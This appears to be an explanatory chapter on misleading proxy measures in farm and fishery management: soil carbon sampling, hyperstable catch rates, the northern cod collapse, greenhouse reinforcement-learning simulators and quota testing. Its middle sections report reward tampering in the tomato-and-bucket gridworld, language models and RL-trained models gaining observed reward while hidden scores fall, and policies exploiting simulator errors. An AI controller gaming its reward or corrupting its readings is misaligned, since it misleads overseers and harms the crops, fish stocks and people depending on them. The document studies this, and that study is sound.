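Ploughing buries stalks and leaves, while reduced tillage keeps them near the surface. A farmer who stops ploughing may therefore find more carbon in the top few centimetres even if the total in the soil hasn't changed. Luo, Wang and Sun (2010), in *Can no-tillage stimulate carbon sequestration in agricultural soils?*, pooled paired experiments that had sampled deep soil. After farmers stopped ploughing, the top 10 centimetres gained about 3.2 tonnes of carbon per hectare, and the layer from 20 to 40 centimetres lost about 3.3. A programme that sampled only the top layer would have credited the gain without detecting the loss.

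Other evidence is more favourable to reduced tillage. Angers and Eriksen-Hamel (2008), in *Full-inversion tillage and organic carbon distribution in soil profiles*, also found that unploughed soils held less carbon than ploughed soils at the bottom of the old plough layer, but they held about 5 tonnes per hectare more overall. Kravchenko and Robertson (2011), in *Whole-profile soil carbon stocks*, warn that deep samples are so variable that a study can easily miss a real difference. Adding deeper layers to the total can therefore hide a real gain near the surface. Deep sampling is still necessary, but a non-significant difference in total carbon from a few deep cores doesn't prove that the carbon only moved between layers.

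Changes in soil density cause a further error. Suppose soil that is 1.5% carbon compacts from 1.3 to 1.4 tonnes per cubic metre after ploughing stops. The top 30 centimetres now appear to hold 63 tonnes of carbon per hectare instead of 58.5, although the soil has gained no carbon. That false gain of 4.5 tonnes equals 15 years of real gains at 0.3 tonnes a year. Soil scientists avoid this error by comparing equal masses of soil instead of equal depths.

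The evidence for these carbon errors comes from field experiments and human accounting, not from learned controllers. In the 2000s, the Chicago Climate Exchange, a voluntary carbon market, credited farmers with a fixed amount of carbon per acre for reduced tillage. A controller rewarded under that rule would stop ploughing wherever the credit exceeded the cost, whether or not the soil gained carbon. If it were instead rewarded for the carbon measured in shallow samples taken to a fixed depth, it could also earn credit by driving heavy machinery over the field, because compaction packs more soil, and therefore more carbon, into each sample.

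## Readings that stay high while the crop or fish stock declines

When a controller compacts a field to raise its carbon reading, the laboratory's measurement is correct, but the sample no longer represents the field as the designers assumed. A controller can also interfere with the measurement itself. Suppose a greenhouse controller earns reward for keeping the air below 26 °C, and one of its misting nozzles sprays the thermometer. At 30 °C and 50% relative humidity, a wet thermometer in moving air shows about 22 °C because evaporation cools it. The controller then earns its full reward while the air around the plants is 30 °C.

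A grower checking the controller can detect the wet thermometer in a minute by comparing it with a dry one, but no test of the laboratory's equipment would reveal that the soil is compacted.

### A bucket that makes every tomato look watered

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) includes a simple test of whether a controller will tamper with its own readings. The controller moves around a small grid and waters tomato plants by stepping onto their cells. At every step, each watered plant has a 3% chance of drying out. The reward is the number of plants that appear watered. If the controller steps onto the cell containing a bucket, it puts the bucket over its head and every plant appears watered, although none has changed. A second score, hidden from the controller, counts the plants that are actually watered.

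A controller that stays in the bucket cell earns the highest possible reward at every step, even as the plants dry out. If all the plants start out watered and the controller goes straight to the bucket, about half of them are dry after 23 steps and 95% are dry by the end of a 100-step episode.

Leike and colleagues trained two standard RL algorithms for a million steps each. As expected, both learned to use the bucket instead of watering the plants, since neither had any means of avoiding the problem. The researchers concede that the test can seem unfair, because a controller that receives only a reward can't distinguish the bucket from a clever solution, such as a sprinkler that waters everything at once. (In the tomato world that Laidlaw and colleagues later used, the misleading cell is a sprinkler.) Leike and colleagues reply that designers of real systems will make similar mistakes,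 and that a controller can sometimes detect a false reading if it has several sources of information about the same thing. In the greenhouse, a second thermometer out of the nozzle's reach would provide another source.

### Language models in the same garden

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted these grids into rows of characters and gave them to four language models without further training. At each of up to 50 steps, a model received the grid, along with its last four observations and moves, and chose a direction. The table gives average scores for the tomato world.

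| Model | Observed reward (maximum about 55) | Hidden measure (maximum about 15) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |

GPT-5-mini had the highest observed reward and the lowest hidden score. Qwen3-235B-Instruct's observed reward and hidden score were identical, which suggests that it never used the bucket, but its hidden score was only a third of the maximum.

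These models were probably not gaming anything. The prompts specified which character they were and which moves they could make, but did not tell them to water tomatoes or that they were being scored. A model that stepped into the bucket cell may have taken it for a destination. Similarly, in another grid, Qwen3-235B-Thinking mistook a cell that could shut it down for an item to collect and walked into it.

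Çağatan and Zhao address this objection with an experiment on a different grid, a version of the boat race in which the boat can collect reward by going back and forth over one cell. When they told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22. Qwen3-235B-Thinking had scored 48 without any instruction, so they conclude that missing instructions were not the main problem. This is a weak reply for the tomato world, because the boat race has no bucket and the model they retested showed no gap with the tomatoes. The instruction also closed more than half the difference between the two models' scores, which suggests that instructions matter a lot.

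Çağatan and Zhao's training experiments are better evidence. They used reinforcement learning to train smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. In the boat race, the two largest models ended up with an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden score near zero. This gap was absent before training, so the reward did shape the behaviour. But they did not train any model on the tomato world, so the 2017 result remains the main evidence that training on a corruptible reading teaches a controller to corrupt it.

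By late 2026, all four models in the table were well behind the strongest available. Their scores are weak evidence of how a current model would look after real tomatoes, especially if the grower states the goal in plain words.

### Catch rates that stay high as the fish disappear

Fisheries provide the best-documented example of a reading that is accurate but misleading. Counting fish with research vessels is expensive, while fishing boats produce data every day. Agencies therefore often estimate changes in a stock from catch per unit effort, such as the tonnes caught per day at sea. A common formula for the relationship is

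index = q · B^β

where B is the size of the stock, q measures how effective the boats are, and β measures how closely the catch rate follows the stock. If boats fished at random places, β would be about 1, and half as many fish would mean half the catch per day. But skippers go where the fish are. If a shrinking stock also gathers in a few dense schools, boats can fill their nets almost as quickly as before. β is then below 1, which fisheries scientists call hyperstability.

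| Fall in the stock | Fall in the index, β = 1 | β = 0.7 | β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 38% | 19% |
| 75% | 75% | 62% | 34% |
| 90% | 90% | 80% | 50% |

In a severe case, with β at 0.3, the stock can fall by 90% while the index falls by only half. In *Is catch-per-unit-effort proportional to abundance?*, Harley, Myers and Dunn (2001) compared 297 series of catch rates with research surveys and found typical values of β between about 0.64 and 0.75.

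Crews get better sonar, nets and engines over time, which raises q and adds a second error. The next table uses the example bay, where the fleet takes 150 tonnes a year from a stock that starts at 500 tonnes. It assumes a β of 0.3, and the last column also assumes that the boats become 3% more effective each year. All figures are percentages of the starting value.

| After year | True stock | Index, same boats | Index, improving boats |
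|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73 | 91 | 105 |
| 8 | 49 | 81 | 102 |
| 10 | 23 | 64 | 86 |
| 11 | 3 | 34 | 47 |

If the boats keep improving, the index is still above its starting value after eight years, when half of the fish are gone. An agency that tried to protect the stock by adding this index to the controller's reward would be rewarding the overfishing.

If a controller only sets the quota, the fault for this error lies with whoever chose the index, by the convention in the first section, since skippers search for fish under any manager. A controller that also decides where the boats go can raise the index itself. Suppose 80% of the fish live in the eastern half of the bay, the boats divide their time equally between the two halves, and the catch rate in each half is proportional to the fish there. Sending every boat east would raise the catch per day by 60% with no change in the number of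 fish. If the controller learned to do this because the index was part of its reward, that would be gaming in the narrow sense.

### Northern cod

Human managers made this mistake with northern cod, which live off Newfoundland and Labrador. Boats caught about 800,000 tonnes in 1968, far more than the stock could support. In 1977 Canada took control of most of the fishing grounds and then set quotas intended to take about a fifth of the stock each year.

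Government scientists estimated the cod stock partly from research surveys and partly from the catch rates of commercial trawlers. Those catch rates improved during the 1980s as crews gained experience and better equipment. Rose and Kulka found in *Hyperaggregation of fish and fisheries* (1999) that the remaining cod also packed together more densely as the stock declined, so trawlers that located them had high catch rates. But fishers near the shore complained of poor catches from the mid-1980s. Many of them used traps, which can't follow the fish.

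In 1989 scientists concluded that the fleet had been taking at least twice the intended share. They advised a quota of 125,000 tonnes for that year, but the government set it at 235,000. In July 1992 Canada closed the fishery, which put about 30,000 people out of work. The government did not formally end the moratorium until 2024.

Catch rates explain only part of the northern cod collapse. Walters and Maguire (1996), in *Lessons for stock assessment from the northern cod collapse*, warn that using commercial catch rates to track a stock carries a major risk of overestimating it. But the research surveys were also erratic, with an unusually high reading in 1986, and scientists still disagree about how much cold water contributed to the collapse. Catch rates misled managers mainly before 1989. After that, managers had a clear warning but cut the quota by much less than scientists advised.

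### Stock estimates that later prove too high

Current stock assessments combine catch histories with surveys, fish ages, growth rates and assumptions about natural deaths, in models that can have more than 40 parameters and settings. Nobody can check the result against a true count. In *Stock assessment models overstate sustainability of the world's fisheries* (2024), Edgar, Bates and colleagues instead compared older estimates with the latest assessment's estimate for the same stock and year, which draws on more data. They made 756 such comparisons across 230 stocks.

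Earlier assessments had overestimated 66% of the stocks and underestimated 33%. On average, they put the stock 11.5% too high relative to its historical peak, but 17% of the older estimates were more than one and a half times the later figure, and 8.5% were more than double. The errors were largest for collapsed stocks, where they do the most harm. Edgar and colleagues' statistical model implies that, judged with 14 years of hindsight, older assessments had overestimated collapsed stocks by a factor of two and underestimated healthy, unfished stocks by about a fifth.

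For overfished stocks, the error was largest in the final year of each assessment, the year managers use to set quotas. This can create what Edgar and colleagues call a phantom recovery. If a stock has been flat for a decade and the model overestimates its size only in the last year or two, the graph turns upwards at the end. The next assessment corrects those years and puts the upturn in newer ones. Managers can therefore see the start of a recovery in every assessment even though the stock stays flat.

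Froese and Pauly (2024), in *Taking stock of global fisheries*, supported these findings. They recommended correcting for the known bias, using simpler models and, when in doubt, basing decisions on the lower end of the estimated range. Ray Hilborn, a fisheries scientist at the University of Washington, objected in a news story reposted by Saving Seafood (2024) that many of the measures Edgar and colleagues call for already exist. Many agencies do look for systematic revisions between assessments, and reviewers can reject a model that has large ones. But this is an objection to the remedies, not to the size of the bias. Edgar and colleagues also found no sign that recent assessments were less biased than older ones.

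A statistical problem may exaggerate the contrast between overfished and healthy stocks. Even if assessments had only random errors and no bias, the stocks that the latest assessment puts unusually low would include many that it underestimates, so their older estimates would look too high by comparison. Edgar and colleagues got similar results when they classified stocks by their condition five years earlier, but that doesn't remove the problem if the classification still comes from the latest assessment. The effect is less of a concern for the 11.5% average, which covers all the stocks.

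The effect of such errors on a quota rule depends on their size. Suppose the agency in the example bay follows the rule of leaving 500 tonnes in the water, and the boats can still land at most 150 tonnes a year. If every estimate is 11.5% too high, the stock settles at about 436 tonnes and the catch at 123 tonnes a year, almost the same as the 125 tonnes possible with accurate estimates. If every estimate is double the true figure, the fleet takes 150 tonnes a year for nine years and reduces the stock to below 190 tonnes. The quota then swings between almost nothing and 150 tonnes from one year to the next, and the catch averages only about 80 tonnes. The average bias therefore does little harm under a rule that responds to the stock, but the errors for depleted stocks could be a serious problem.

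### What quota controllers observe

Most experiments with learned quotas have avoided these errors by giving the controller better information than any agency has. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions*, the controller received the exact size of the simulated stock each year. Across 100 simulated runs, its total reward was indistinguishable from that of the mathematically optimal policy.

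When applied to data from 1986 to 2014, the learned policy would have closed the Argentine hake fishery, after first setting quotas well below actual catches. This comparison favors the policy because its inputs came from a database of stock assessments consulted in 2020, so the estimate for 1995, for example, could reflect data collected years later. If assessments at the time were too optimistic, as Edgar and colleagues found for many overfished stocks, the policy would have recommended higher quotas. According to the study that tested the policy, nobody can know whether the lower quotas would have led to a recovery.

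*Using machine learning to inform harvest control rule design* gave its controllers less information. It simulated walleye, a freshwater fish caught by anglers in Alberta, Canada's lakes. The model follows 20 age groups, and in about one year in forty, 10 to 30 times as many young fish as usual join the population. A simulated net survey measures the total weight of the stock and the average weight of a fish, each with a typical error of 10%. The study trained one controller on the total weight alone and another on both readings, then compared them with simpler rules for three goals. Higher scores are better, but the three columns use different scales.

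| Policy | Largest total catch | Large and steady catches | Trophy fish only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same share of the stock every year | 237 | 401 | 96 |
| Canada's default precautionary rule | 229 | 365 | 91 |
| Precautionary rule with optimised settings | 253 | 402 | 89 |
| Learned, total weight only | 250 | 402 | 93 |
| Learned, total and average weight | 249 | 391 | 127 |

The extra reading meaningfully improved results for only one of the three goals, trophy fishing, where small fish have no value. The researchers had expected it to help with all three. A drop in average weight indicates that a large group of young fish has arrived. When managing for trophy fish, the controller responds by stopping fishing until most of them are roughly 8 to 15 years old, then takes up to three quarters of the vulnerable stock in a year.

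These results apply to readings that are correct on average. The simulated survey draws a new random error every year and doesn't tend to read too high when fish are scarce. A second reading might help much more if the first one were hyperstable. Heavy fishing tends to leave a stock of young, small fish, so a falling average weight could warn the controller that a steady catch rate is misleading, though the walleye experiment didn't test this. Average weight can also fall after a good year for young fish, so the signal is ambiguous.

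Information about other species can also help. *Pretty darn good control* (2023) trained controllers on models of up to three interacting species, and the learned policies adjusted the harvest of one species in response to the numbers of the others. In the more complex models, they did significantly better than a constant-escapement rule based only on the harvested species. Using such a policy would require reliable estimates of all three stocks, and many agencies struggle to get a reliable estimate of even one.

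A controller can also make better use of the readings it already has. *Resolving the measurement uncertainty paradox in ecological management* (2018) describes a manager who wants to leave 50 units of fish in the water. Four years of measurements close to 50 lead to quotas of 1, 4, 0 and 1. In the fifth year the survey finds 75, and a rule that uses only the latest measurement raises the quota to 25. After four readings near 50, the jump is more likely to be partly measurement error. The paper therefore recommends policies that estimate the stock from all past observations and adjust the estimate gradually as new ones arrive.

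This works well against random errors, which tend to cancel out over time, but not against hyperstability, which makes every reading too high as the stock falls. A controller that combined ten years of catch rates while assuming that β is 1 would become more confident in a wrong estimate of the stock. The designers would have to include β in the model of how readings arise, and they can estimate β only by comparing catch rates with an independent survey. Agencies can test a quota rule in simulations before they use it, but only against errors that someone has thought to include.

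*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) includes a fishery among its test problems, but the controllers there still observe the size of the stock directly. The test therefore can't show how a more patient controller would perform with a misleading index. It does penalise short-sightedness, since a controller that maximises each period's profit empties the fishery in about 15 steps.

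*Optimal Harvesting under Stochastic Control* (2026), which calculates harvest rules mathematically rather than by reinforcement learning, uses each country's annual catch as a stand-in for its fish stock. It acknowledges that catch may not reflect abundance and recommends using direct estimates in future. In the example bay, relying on catch would hide the decline for eleven years.

Research surveys that sample the same places every year avoid most of these problems, because neither the skippers nor the controller can move them to where the fish are. Edgar and colleagues recommend such surveys, along with monitoring in marine reserves where nobody fishes. Surveys become essential once a quota rule closes a fishery, because the boats that supplied the catch rates stop fishing and the agency needs other data to decide when to reopen it.

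## Simulator errors that a trained policy can exploit: greenhouse control

Even a controller with perfect readings can learn a bad policy if its simulator responds to its actions differently than a real crop would. Greenhouses are a good place to study this problem because researchers have detailed simulators and records from real crops that AI helped to manage.

Van Laatum, van Henten and Boersma (2024), in *GreenLight-Gym*, provide a simulated tomato greenhouse for training controllers. At each step the controller receives the indoor temperature, humidity and carbon dioxide (CO₂), the temperature of the heating pipes and leaves, the weight of the fruit, the time and the weather outside. It then sets six actuators: the heating, the CO₂ supply, the roof vents, the lamps, a screen that keeps heat in and a screen that blocks light. Bie, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Calibration-First Reward-Component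 Auditing for Reinforcement Learning Control in Smart Greenhouses*, who audited rewards in this simulator, use steps of 15 minutes, or 96 decisions a day. The reward at each step is

value of fruit growth − cost of heat, CO₂ and electricity − penalties

The penalties apply when temperature is outside 15–34 °C, CO₂ is outside 300–1,600 parts per million (ppm) or relative humidity is outside 50–85%.

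The controller earns reward as the tomatoes grow, so it doesn't have to wait for the harvest. The simulator calculates this growth from light, temperature and CO₂ using equations with 208 parameters, and any error in them becomes an error in the reward.

### Why training finds the errors

Suppose 1,000 policies would each earn €5 per square metre in a real greenhouse, and the simulator's estimate for each is off by a random amount, typically €1. The errors average out to zero, but the best-scoring policy will appear to earn about €8.20, because choosing the highest score selects the largest error in a policy's favour. A wider search makes the overestimate larger, so the best of a million policies will appear to earn about €9.90.

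Real simulator errors are systematic, which helps the training algorithm find them. For example, a simulator might leave out fungal disease. On a cold night, opening the vents dries the air but lets out heat. If that heat costs 2 cents per square metre, a policy that keeps the vents shut for 100 nights saves €2 per square metre. Closing the vents slightly more always scores slightly better, so training can move towards the error in small steps. In a real greenhouse, the damp air might raise the chance of an outbreak costing €10 per square metre from 5% to 35%. That adds an expected loss of €3, so the policy does €1 per square metre worse than the one it replaced.

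Van Laatum and colleagues similarly warn that a controller trained purely for profit could earn high rewards in bad conditions if the model leaves out the harm that extreme humidity does to a crop. Their humidity penalty stands in for that harm, and how well it works depends on the limits the designers choose.

When a simulator underestimates the benefit of an action, the error is less dangerous than an overestimate but harder to notice. The controller avoids the action, so the grower never learns what it would have earned.

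Evidence from outside greenhouses suggests that the gap between simulator and reality can be large. In *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026), an agent trained in simulation scored below 0.03 on two systems with real-world components, on a scale where 1 usually means human performance. Turchetta and colleagues expect the gap to be larger in farming than in the usual applications of reinforcement learning, and call it the biggest practical barrier to using their results on real farms.

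### Soybeans in early April

Turchetta and colleagues also report a suspected case of a policy exploiting a simulator error. In their 19-year experiment with maize and soybeans, the controller chose both the crop and the planting week, which could range from early April to mid-June. It usually planted soybeans around the start of this period, which gave the plants longer to grow and raised the yield. Planting that early risks losing the crop to a freeze, but no crop froze in any of the simulations. Turchetta and colleagues suggest that the simulator's parameter for cold tolerance and damage may be too low.

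The policy may not be exploiting an error, because soybeans emerge slowly from cold soil and seeds still underground can escape a frost that would kill seedlings. One test would be to correct the parameter against field records of frost damage, retrain the controller and see whether it plants later.

The financial advantage of the learned policy was small enough for a few frosts to erase. In training, it earned about $1,350 per hectare per year, compared with $1,300 for planting soybeans every year on the date that the simulator's documentation recommends. Losing one $1,300 crop every 26 years would cancel the difference. (A farmer could replant after a freeze, which would cost less than losing the whole crop.)

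### Competitions with real crops

Wageningen University & Research tested AI-run greenhouses on real crops in its Autonomous Greenhouse Challenges. *Remote Control of Greenhouse Vegetable Production with Artificial Intelligence* (Hemming, de Zwart et al., 2019) describes the first challenge, in which five teams grew cucumbers from August to December 2018. Each team had one compartment of 96 square metres, and Dutch growers ran a sixth by hand. The teams' software sent climate and irrigation settings to the greenhouse over the internet, while staff did the pruning and picking. Net profit counted for 50% of a team's score and sustainability for 20%. A jury awarded the other 30% for the algorithm itself, including its novelty and how well it ran without human intervention.

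The second challenge used the same layout to grow cherry tomatoes from December 2019 to May 2020, with net profit as the main goal. *Cherry Tomato Production in Intelligent Greenhouses* (Hemming, de Zwart and colleagues, 2020) reports the results. The table gives net profit in euros per square metre, before deducting the cost of the building and equipment.

| | Cucumbers, 2018 | Cherry tomatoes, 2020 |
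|---|---|---|
| Most profitable AI team | 24.78 | 6.86 |
| Second | 20.03 | 6.27 |
| Third | 17.15 | 3.59 |
| Fourth | 15.10 | 3.35 |
| Fifth | 7.38 | 3.19 |
| Growers | 21.18 | 3.10 |

One AI team beat the growers in 2018, and all five did in 2020. The top two teams in 2020 made about twice the growers' profit, but the other three were ahead by less than 50 cents. With only one compartment per team, differences that small could come from chance. The published profits for 2020 also don't equal the published income minus costs, although the growers come last on either calculation. Part of the growers' deficit arose because they doubled the number of stems late in the season, and the extra labour cost more than the extra fruit was worth.

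These results are stronger evidence for AI-assisted growing than for autonomous control. The most profitable team in 2018 relied on a hand-written expert policy, and every team in 2020 kept people involved in its decisions. *Autonomous Greenhouse Cultivation of Dwarf Tomato*, a later paper, describes autonomous control of climate and irrigation as proven on an experimental scale and nearing commercial use.

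In 2018 the organisers had few real records to offer for training, so they generated artificial data with a climate model and a cucumber model. These models left out pests and disease. In November one team, The Croperators, found small spots of fungus and had to dry the air by turning off the misting system, opening the vents and heating the pipes, which steeply increased its heating use. Another team, deep_greens, lost its remote connection and gave its plants very little water for several days, a situation the models also hadn't simulated, and it finished last.

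However, a policy that looks like an exploit can also succeed. The 2020 winner, Automatoes, allowed high humidity and kept ventilation low where it could, as a simulator that doesn't model disease would favour. It used 12.9 megajoules of heat per kilogram of tomatoes, compared with the growers' 33.0, and still had the largest harvest. One good season in one compartment doesn't show how often this humidity would lead to disease.

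### Did the teams optimise the scoring rule?

A few signs suggest that teams fitted their decisions to the competition's rules. The organisers fixed the last tomato harvest for 29 May 2020, and two teams turned up the heat towards the end, probably to ripen the remaining fruit in time. Everyone, including the growers, also cut off the tops of the plants in the second half of April so that the plants would stop growing fruit that couldn't ripen by the deadline. This is the end-of-episode effect in a real greenhouse, but it did no harm because the crop was finished anyway.

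CO₂ cost 8 cents per kilogram for the first 12 kilograms per square metre and 20 cents per kilogram after that. The heaviest user stopped at 11.7 kilograms per square metre. This might be a coincidence, and if it was deliberate, it was a sensible response to the price.

Lamp use shows more clearly how the rule shapes the strategy. The most profitable team in 2018 used as much artificial light as it could and spent 23% more on electricity than the growers. Hemming and colleagues explain that this was profitable because electricity was cheap. In the simulator of van Laatum and colleagues, where electricity was expensive, the learned controllers hardly used the lamps. Both strategies follow from the prices, and neither is gaming in the narrow sense.

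The second challenge, in 2020, made such fitting easier because the teams knew every price in advance. In 2018 the organisers had revealed cucumber prices week by week. Knowing the prices may have helped the AI teams do better in 2020, although the crop and the season were also different.

After the tomato harvest, Hemming and colleagues used an algorithm to adjust the weekly hours of lighting in their models until the simulated profit was highest. It predicted an extra €3.60 per square metre for the second-placed team, which had earned €6.27. This prediction is probably too high because it comes from maximising simulated profit. The same model had also failed to predict an increase in the harvest during the last two weeks, after the teams had topped the plants.

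### Auditing the reward part by part

Researchers can use records from the challenges to check a simulator against a real greenhouse. In July 2026, Bie and colleagues used them in an audit that split the reward into named parts, recalibrated the simulator and summarised the learned policies as simple rules.

They split the reward because a total score doesn't tell a grower what the controller did to earn it. They kept the simulator's own reward, which combines fruit growth and energy costs, and added seven parts that follow ordinary growing practice:

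| Part | What earns or loses reward |
|---|---|
| Temperature comfort | Earns for air close to the crop's target |
| Temperature direction | Earns for venting when it is too warm and heating when it is too cold |
| CO₂ | Earns for dosing in good daylight with the vents mostly shut; loses for dosing at night |
| Humidity | Earns for moderately humid air, and for venting when the air is too damp |
| Light | Earns for using lamps on dull days; loses for using them at night |
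| Screens | Earns for shade on hot, bright days and insulation at night |
| Control effort | Loses for heating, CO₂ and lamp use |

The training reward was 70% the simulator's own reward and 30% the sum of these parts. Policies trained on it scored about 169.5 on the simulator's own reward, compared with 168.8 for policies trained without the parts. Adding the parts made the reward easier to inspect without lowering the score.

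The parts of the score are proxies too, and they can conflict. Air exactly at the target temperature earns 0.1 points for comfort. According to the published formulas, air 1.6 °C too warm earns only 0.068 for comfort, but fully open vents add 0.05 for acting in the right direction, so the total of 0.118 is higher than the score for air at the target. The policies had little room to exploit this, because Bie and colleagues let the neural network make only small adjustments to the settings of a rule-based controller. That restriction would also have limited any search for errors in the simulator.

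### Recalibrating the simulator

Bie and colleagues recalibrated GreenLight, the model underlying the simulator, using weather and actuator settings recorded in the 2020 tomato challenge. They replayed these in the simulator and compared the simulated temperature, humidity and CO₂ with the measurements. They tried 24 combinations of 12 parameters, such as vent size and boiler capacity, and kept one combination for all the compartments. They used the first half of each three-day period to choose the parameters and the second half to test them.

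On average, recalibration reduced the typical error by 0.18 °C for temperature, 4.3 percentage points for humidity and 563 ppm for CO₂. The CO₂ average depends mostly on one compartment, as the next table shows. Negative numbers in the table mean that the error grew.

| Compartment | Temperature error removed (°C) | Humidity error removed (points) | CO₂ error removed (ppm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AiCU | −0.03 | 4.2 | 113 |
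| Automatoes | −0.83 | 6.4 | 1,759 |
| Digilog | 0.65 | 2.2 | 63 |
| Growers | 0.84 | 4.3 | 91 |

The average of 563 ppm also includes three of the compartments twice, because Bie and colleagues prepared the data in two ways that gave identical results for those three. The average is 506 ppm without the duplicates, and 89 ppm without Automatoes.

The Automatoes result still shows a serious error in the default simulator. Daytime CO₂ in these greenhouses was mostly between 600 and 900 ppm, and an underestimate can't be off by more than the true concentration, so an error of at least 1,759 ppm means the simulated CO₂ was far too high. Some of this may come from translating recorded settings into the simulator's controls. But if the default simulator produces that much CO₂ from so little dosing, a controller could learn to rely on growth that the real gas supply wouldn't produce. The error was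 also largest for the winning team, so a simulator can be least accurate for the most successful strategy.

The new parameters don't describe the real building. The fitted floor area is 15 square metres, while the real compartments measured 96. Three of the 12 parameters ended at the limit of the search range, so a wider search might have produced other values. Bie and colleagues therefore treat the parameters as numbers that fit the data. None of the 12 describes the tomato plant, so any error in how the simulator turns climate into fruit remains.

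### What the scores of 169 and 89 mean

Policies trained in the default simulator scored about 169, and policies trained in the recalibrated one scored about 89. This drop of almost half doesn't measure how much of the original reward came from exploiting errors, because Bie and colleagues trained a separate set of policies in each simulator. Recalibration changed the simulated heating, lamps, vents and gas supply, and even an ideal policy might score much lower with that equipment. The rule-based controller, which wasn't trained in either simulator, scored only about 67 in the recalibrated one.

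The comparison shows that a simulated score depends heavily on parameters that designers might leave at their defaults. A designer who promised growers a return based on the first simulator would have to roughly halve that figure after using the second.

Researchers could test for exploitation by taking the policies trained in the default simulator and running them in the recalibrated one without further training. If the policies scored 88, training in the wrong simulator would have lowered their score very little. A score of 60 would put them below the simple rules and mean that their training had relied on conditions absent from the recalibrated simulator.

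### Turning policies into rules

The last step of the audit approximates each policy with small decision trees, one for each actuator. A tree applies up to four tests in a row, such as whether the sun is bright and whether the air is dry, and then predicts the actuator's setting. If it predicts well, a grower can read the tree instead of the neural network. Bie and colleagues measured how well the trees predict with R², the share of the variation in the settings that a tree explains. In the default simulator, adding the seven parts to the reward raised R² from 0.65 to 0.84 for the heat screen, from 0.63 to 0.84 for the lamps and from 0.59 to 0.75 for the blackout screen. In the recalibrated simulator, R² averaged about 0.94 with or without the seven parts.

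A policy that is easy to summarise isn't necessarily sensible. For the lamps, wind speed was the most important input to the tree under both rewards. Wind cools a greenhouse and lamps warm it, which may explain the result, but a grower would want to know why wind mattered more than sunlight. The trees are probably most useful for finding such questions before the controller runs a greenhouse.

Bie and colleagues also scored the real teams' records on the same seven parts. The simulator added up 96 scores a day while the records gave only one, and correcting this mismatch removed most of the apparent gap in temperature comfort. In 2018, teams with higher scores tended to harvest more cucumbers (rank correlation 0.83), but six teams are too few to rule out chance. The correlation was only 0.20 for the 2020 tomatoes and 0.03 for dwarf tomatoes in a later challenge.

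The audit did not test yield. All the learned policies ran only in simulation, and Bie and colleagues present the method as a check to run before a greenhouse trial.

### Safer controllers, same equations

Two recent methods should make a controller less likely to enter conditions where its model is wrong. In one, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a lettuce controller with a limit on the total amount the climate could stray outside set ranges over 40 days. Violations were 19% lower than with a fixed penalty, and profit was 2.9% higher, which is within the margin of error. Most of the improvement was in humidity control, which may reduce disease, but the simulator doesn't include disease.

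In *RL-Guided MPC for Autonomous Greenhouse Control*, Msaad, Harraway and McAllister (2025) combined reinforcement learning with model predictive control. The controller plans a few hours ahead, carries out the first step, then plans again from the latest readings. A learned policy supplied an estimate of the reward from the rest of the season. The combination earned more total reward than predictive control alone when plans covered only one hour, but the two performed about equally when plans covered more than four. Frequent replanning can correct a forecast that has drifted, although in this study the controller also knew the weather and crop weight exactly.

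Both studies tested their controllers by varying the parameters of the same lettuce model, but not its equations. Msaad and colleagues drew 30 sets of parameters within 5% of their usual values and kept each set for a whole season, so the controller at least had to handle errors that persisted. Liu and colleagues drew new values within 2.5% every half hour. Over the 1,920 steps of a season, those errors almost cancel out, leaving each parameter's average wrong by about 0.03%. Van Laatum and colleagues varied the crop parameters by up to 30%, but they also drew new values at every step.

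Adding noise to a simulator's existing parameters cannot make it model a fungus that its equations leave out. A stronger test would be to run the trained policy in a simulator with different equations, or in a real greenhouse. The greenhouse can be small. *Hybrid Modeling, Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning, and Large Language Model Driven Control* (2025) used a sealed box about half a metre across, with a heater, lights, fans, a water valve and a living plant. A box like that could reveal errors in simulated heat and humidity within days, but finding errors in simulated yield would still require growing a full crop.

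## Testing a policy against many simulated futures before release

The lettuce experiments varied the numbers in one greenhouse model but kept its equations. Fisheries scientists use a more demanding test, called management strategy evaluation (MSE), because they can't wait thirty years to find out whether a quota rule works. They build several rival models of the fish stock, run each proposed rule in all of them, and look for one that performs well across the whole set.

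In each trial, one of the models stands in for the real sea. Each simulated year, it produces survey readings with errors like those of real surveys. The rule receives only these readings, not the true number of fish, and turns them into a quota. The model then removes the catch, adds a year of births, growth and natural deaths, and produces the next readings. After several simulated decades, the scientists score the rule on how much the fleet caught, how much the quota fluctuated and how close the stock came to collapse. Punt, Butterworth and colleagues (2014) write in *Management strategy evaluation* that one of the main difficulties is deciding how plausible each trial is.

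The example bay shows why testing a policy in one model isn't enough. The model used so far assumes that the bay's fish stock grows by at most 50% a year. Suppose a rival model puts the maximum at 30%, and an agency tests three quota rules in both models, starting from 500 tonnes of fish and with perfect counts. The first rule takes 125 tonnes every year. The second takes 20% of the fish present before fishing. The third is a more cautious version of the second. It takes 20% when there are at least 625 tonnes, but reduces that share in proportion as the stock falls below that level.

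| Rule | Average catch, fast growth (t/year) | Stock after 30 years (t) | Average catch, slow growth (t/year) | Stock after 30 years (t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 tonnes | 125 | 500 | 32 | 0 |
| 20% of the fish | 125 | 500 | 69 | 205 |
| 20%, less when fish are scarce | 125 | 500 | 76 | 403 |

The rules tie exactly in the fast-growth model, so testing there could not distinguish them. In the slow-growth model, the fixed quota empties the bay in the eighth year.

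### A quota rule for Atlantic bluefin tuna

In November 2022, the International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas adopted a rule tested in this way. It sets one bluefin quota for the western Atlantic and another for the eastern Atlantic and Mediterranean, because bluefin form two stocks that mix at sea. ICCAT (2022) lists four objectives.

| Objective | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Status | At least a 60% chance that each stock is big enough to give the maximum sustainable yield, without overfishing |
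| Safety | At most a 15% chance of either stock falling below 40% of that size |
| Catch | As large as possible |
| Stability | Quotas rise by at most 20% or fall by at most 35% from one three-year period to the next |

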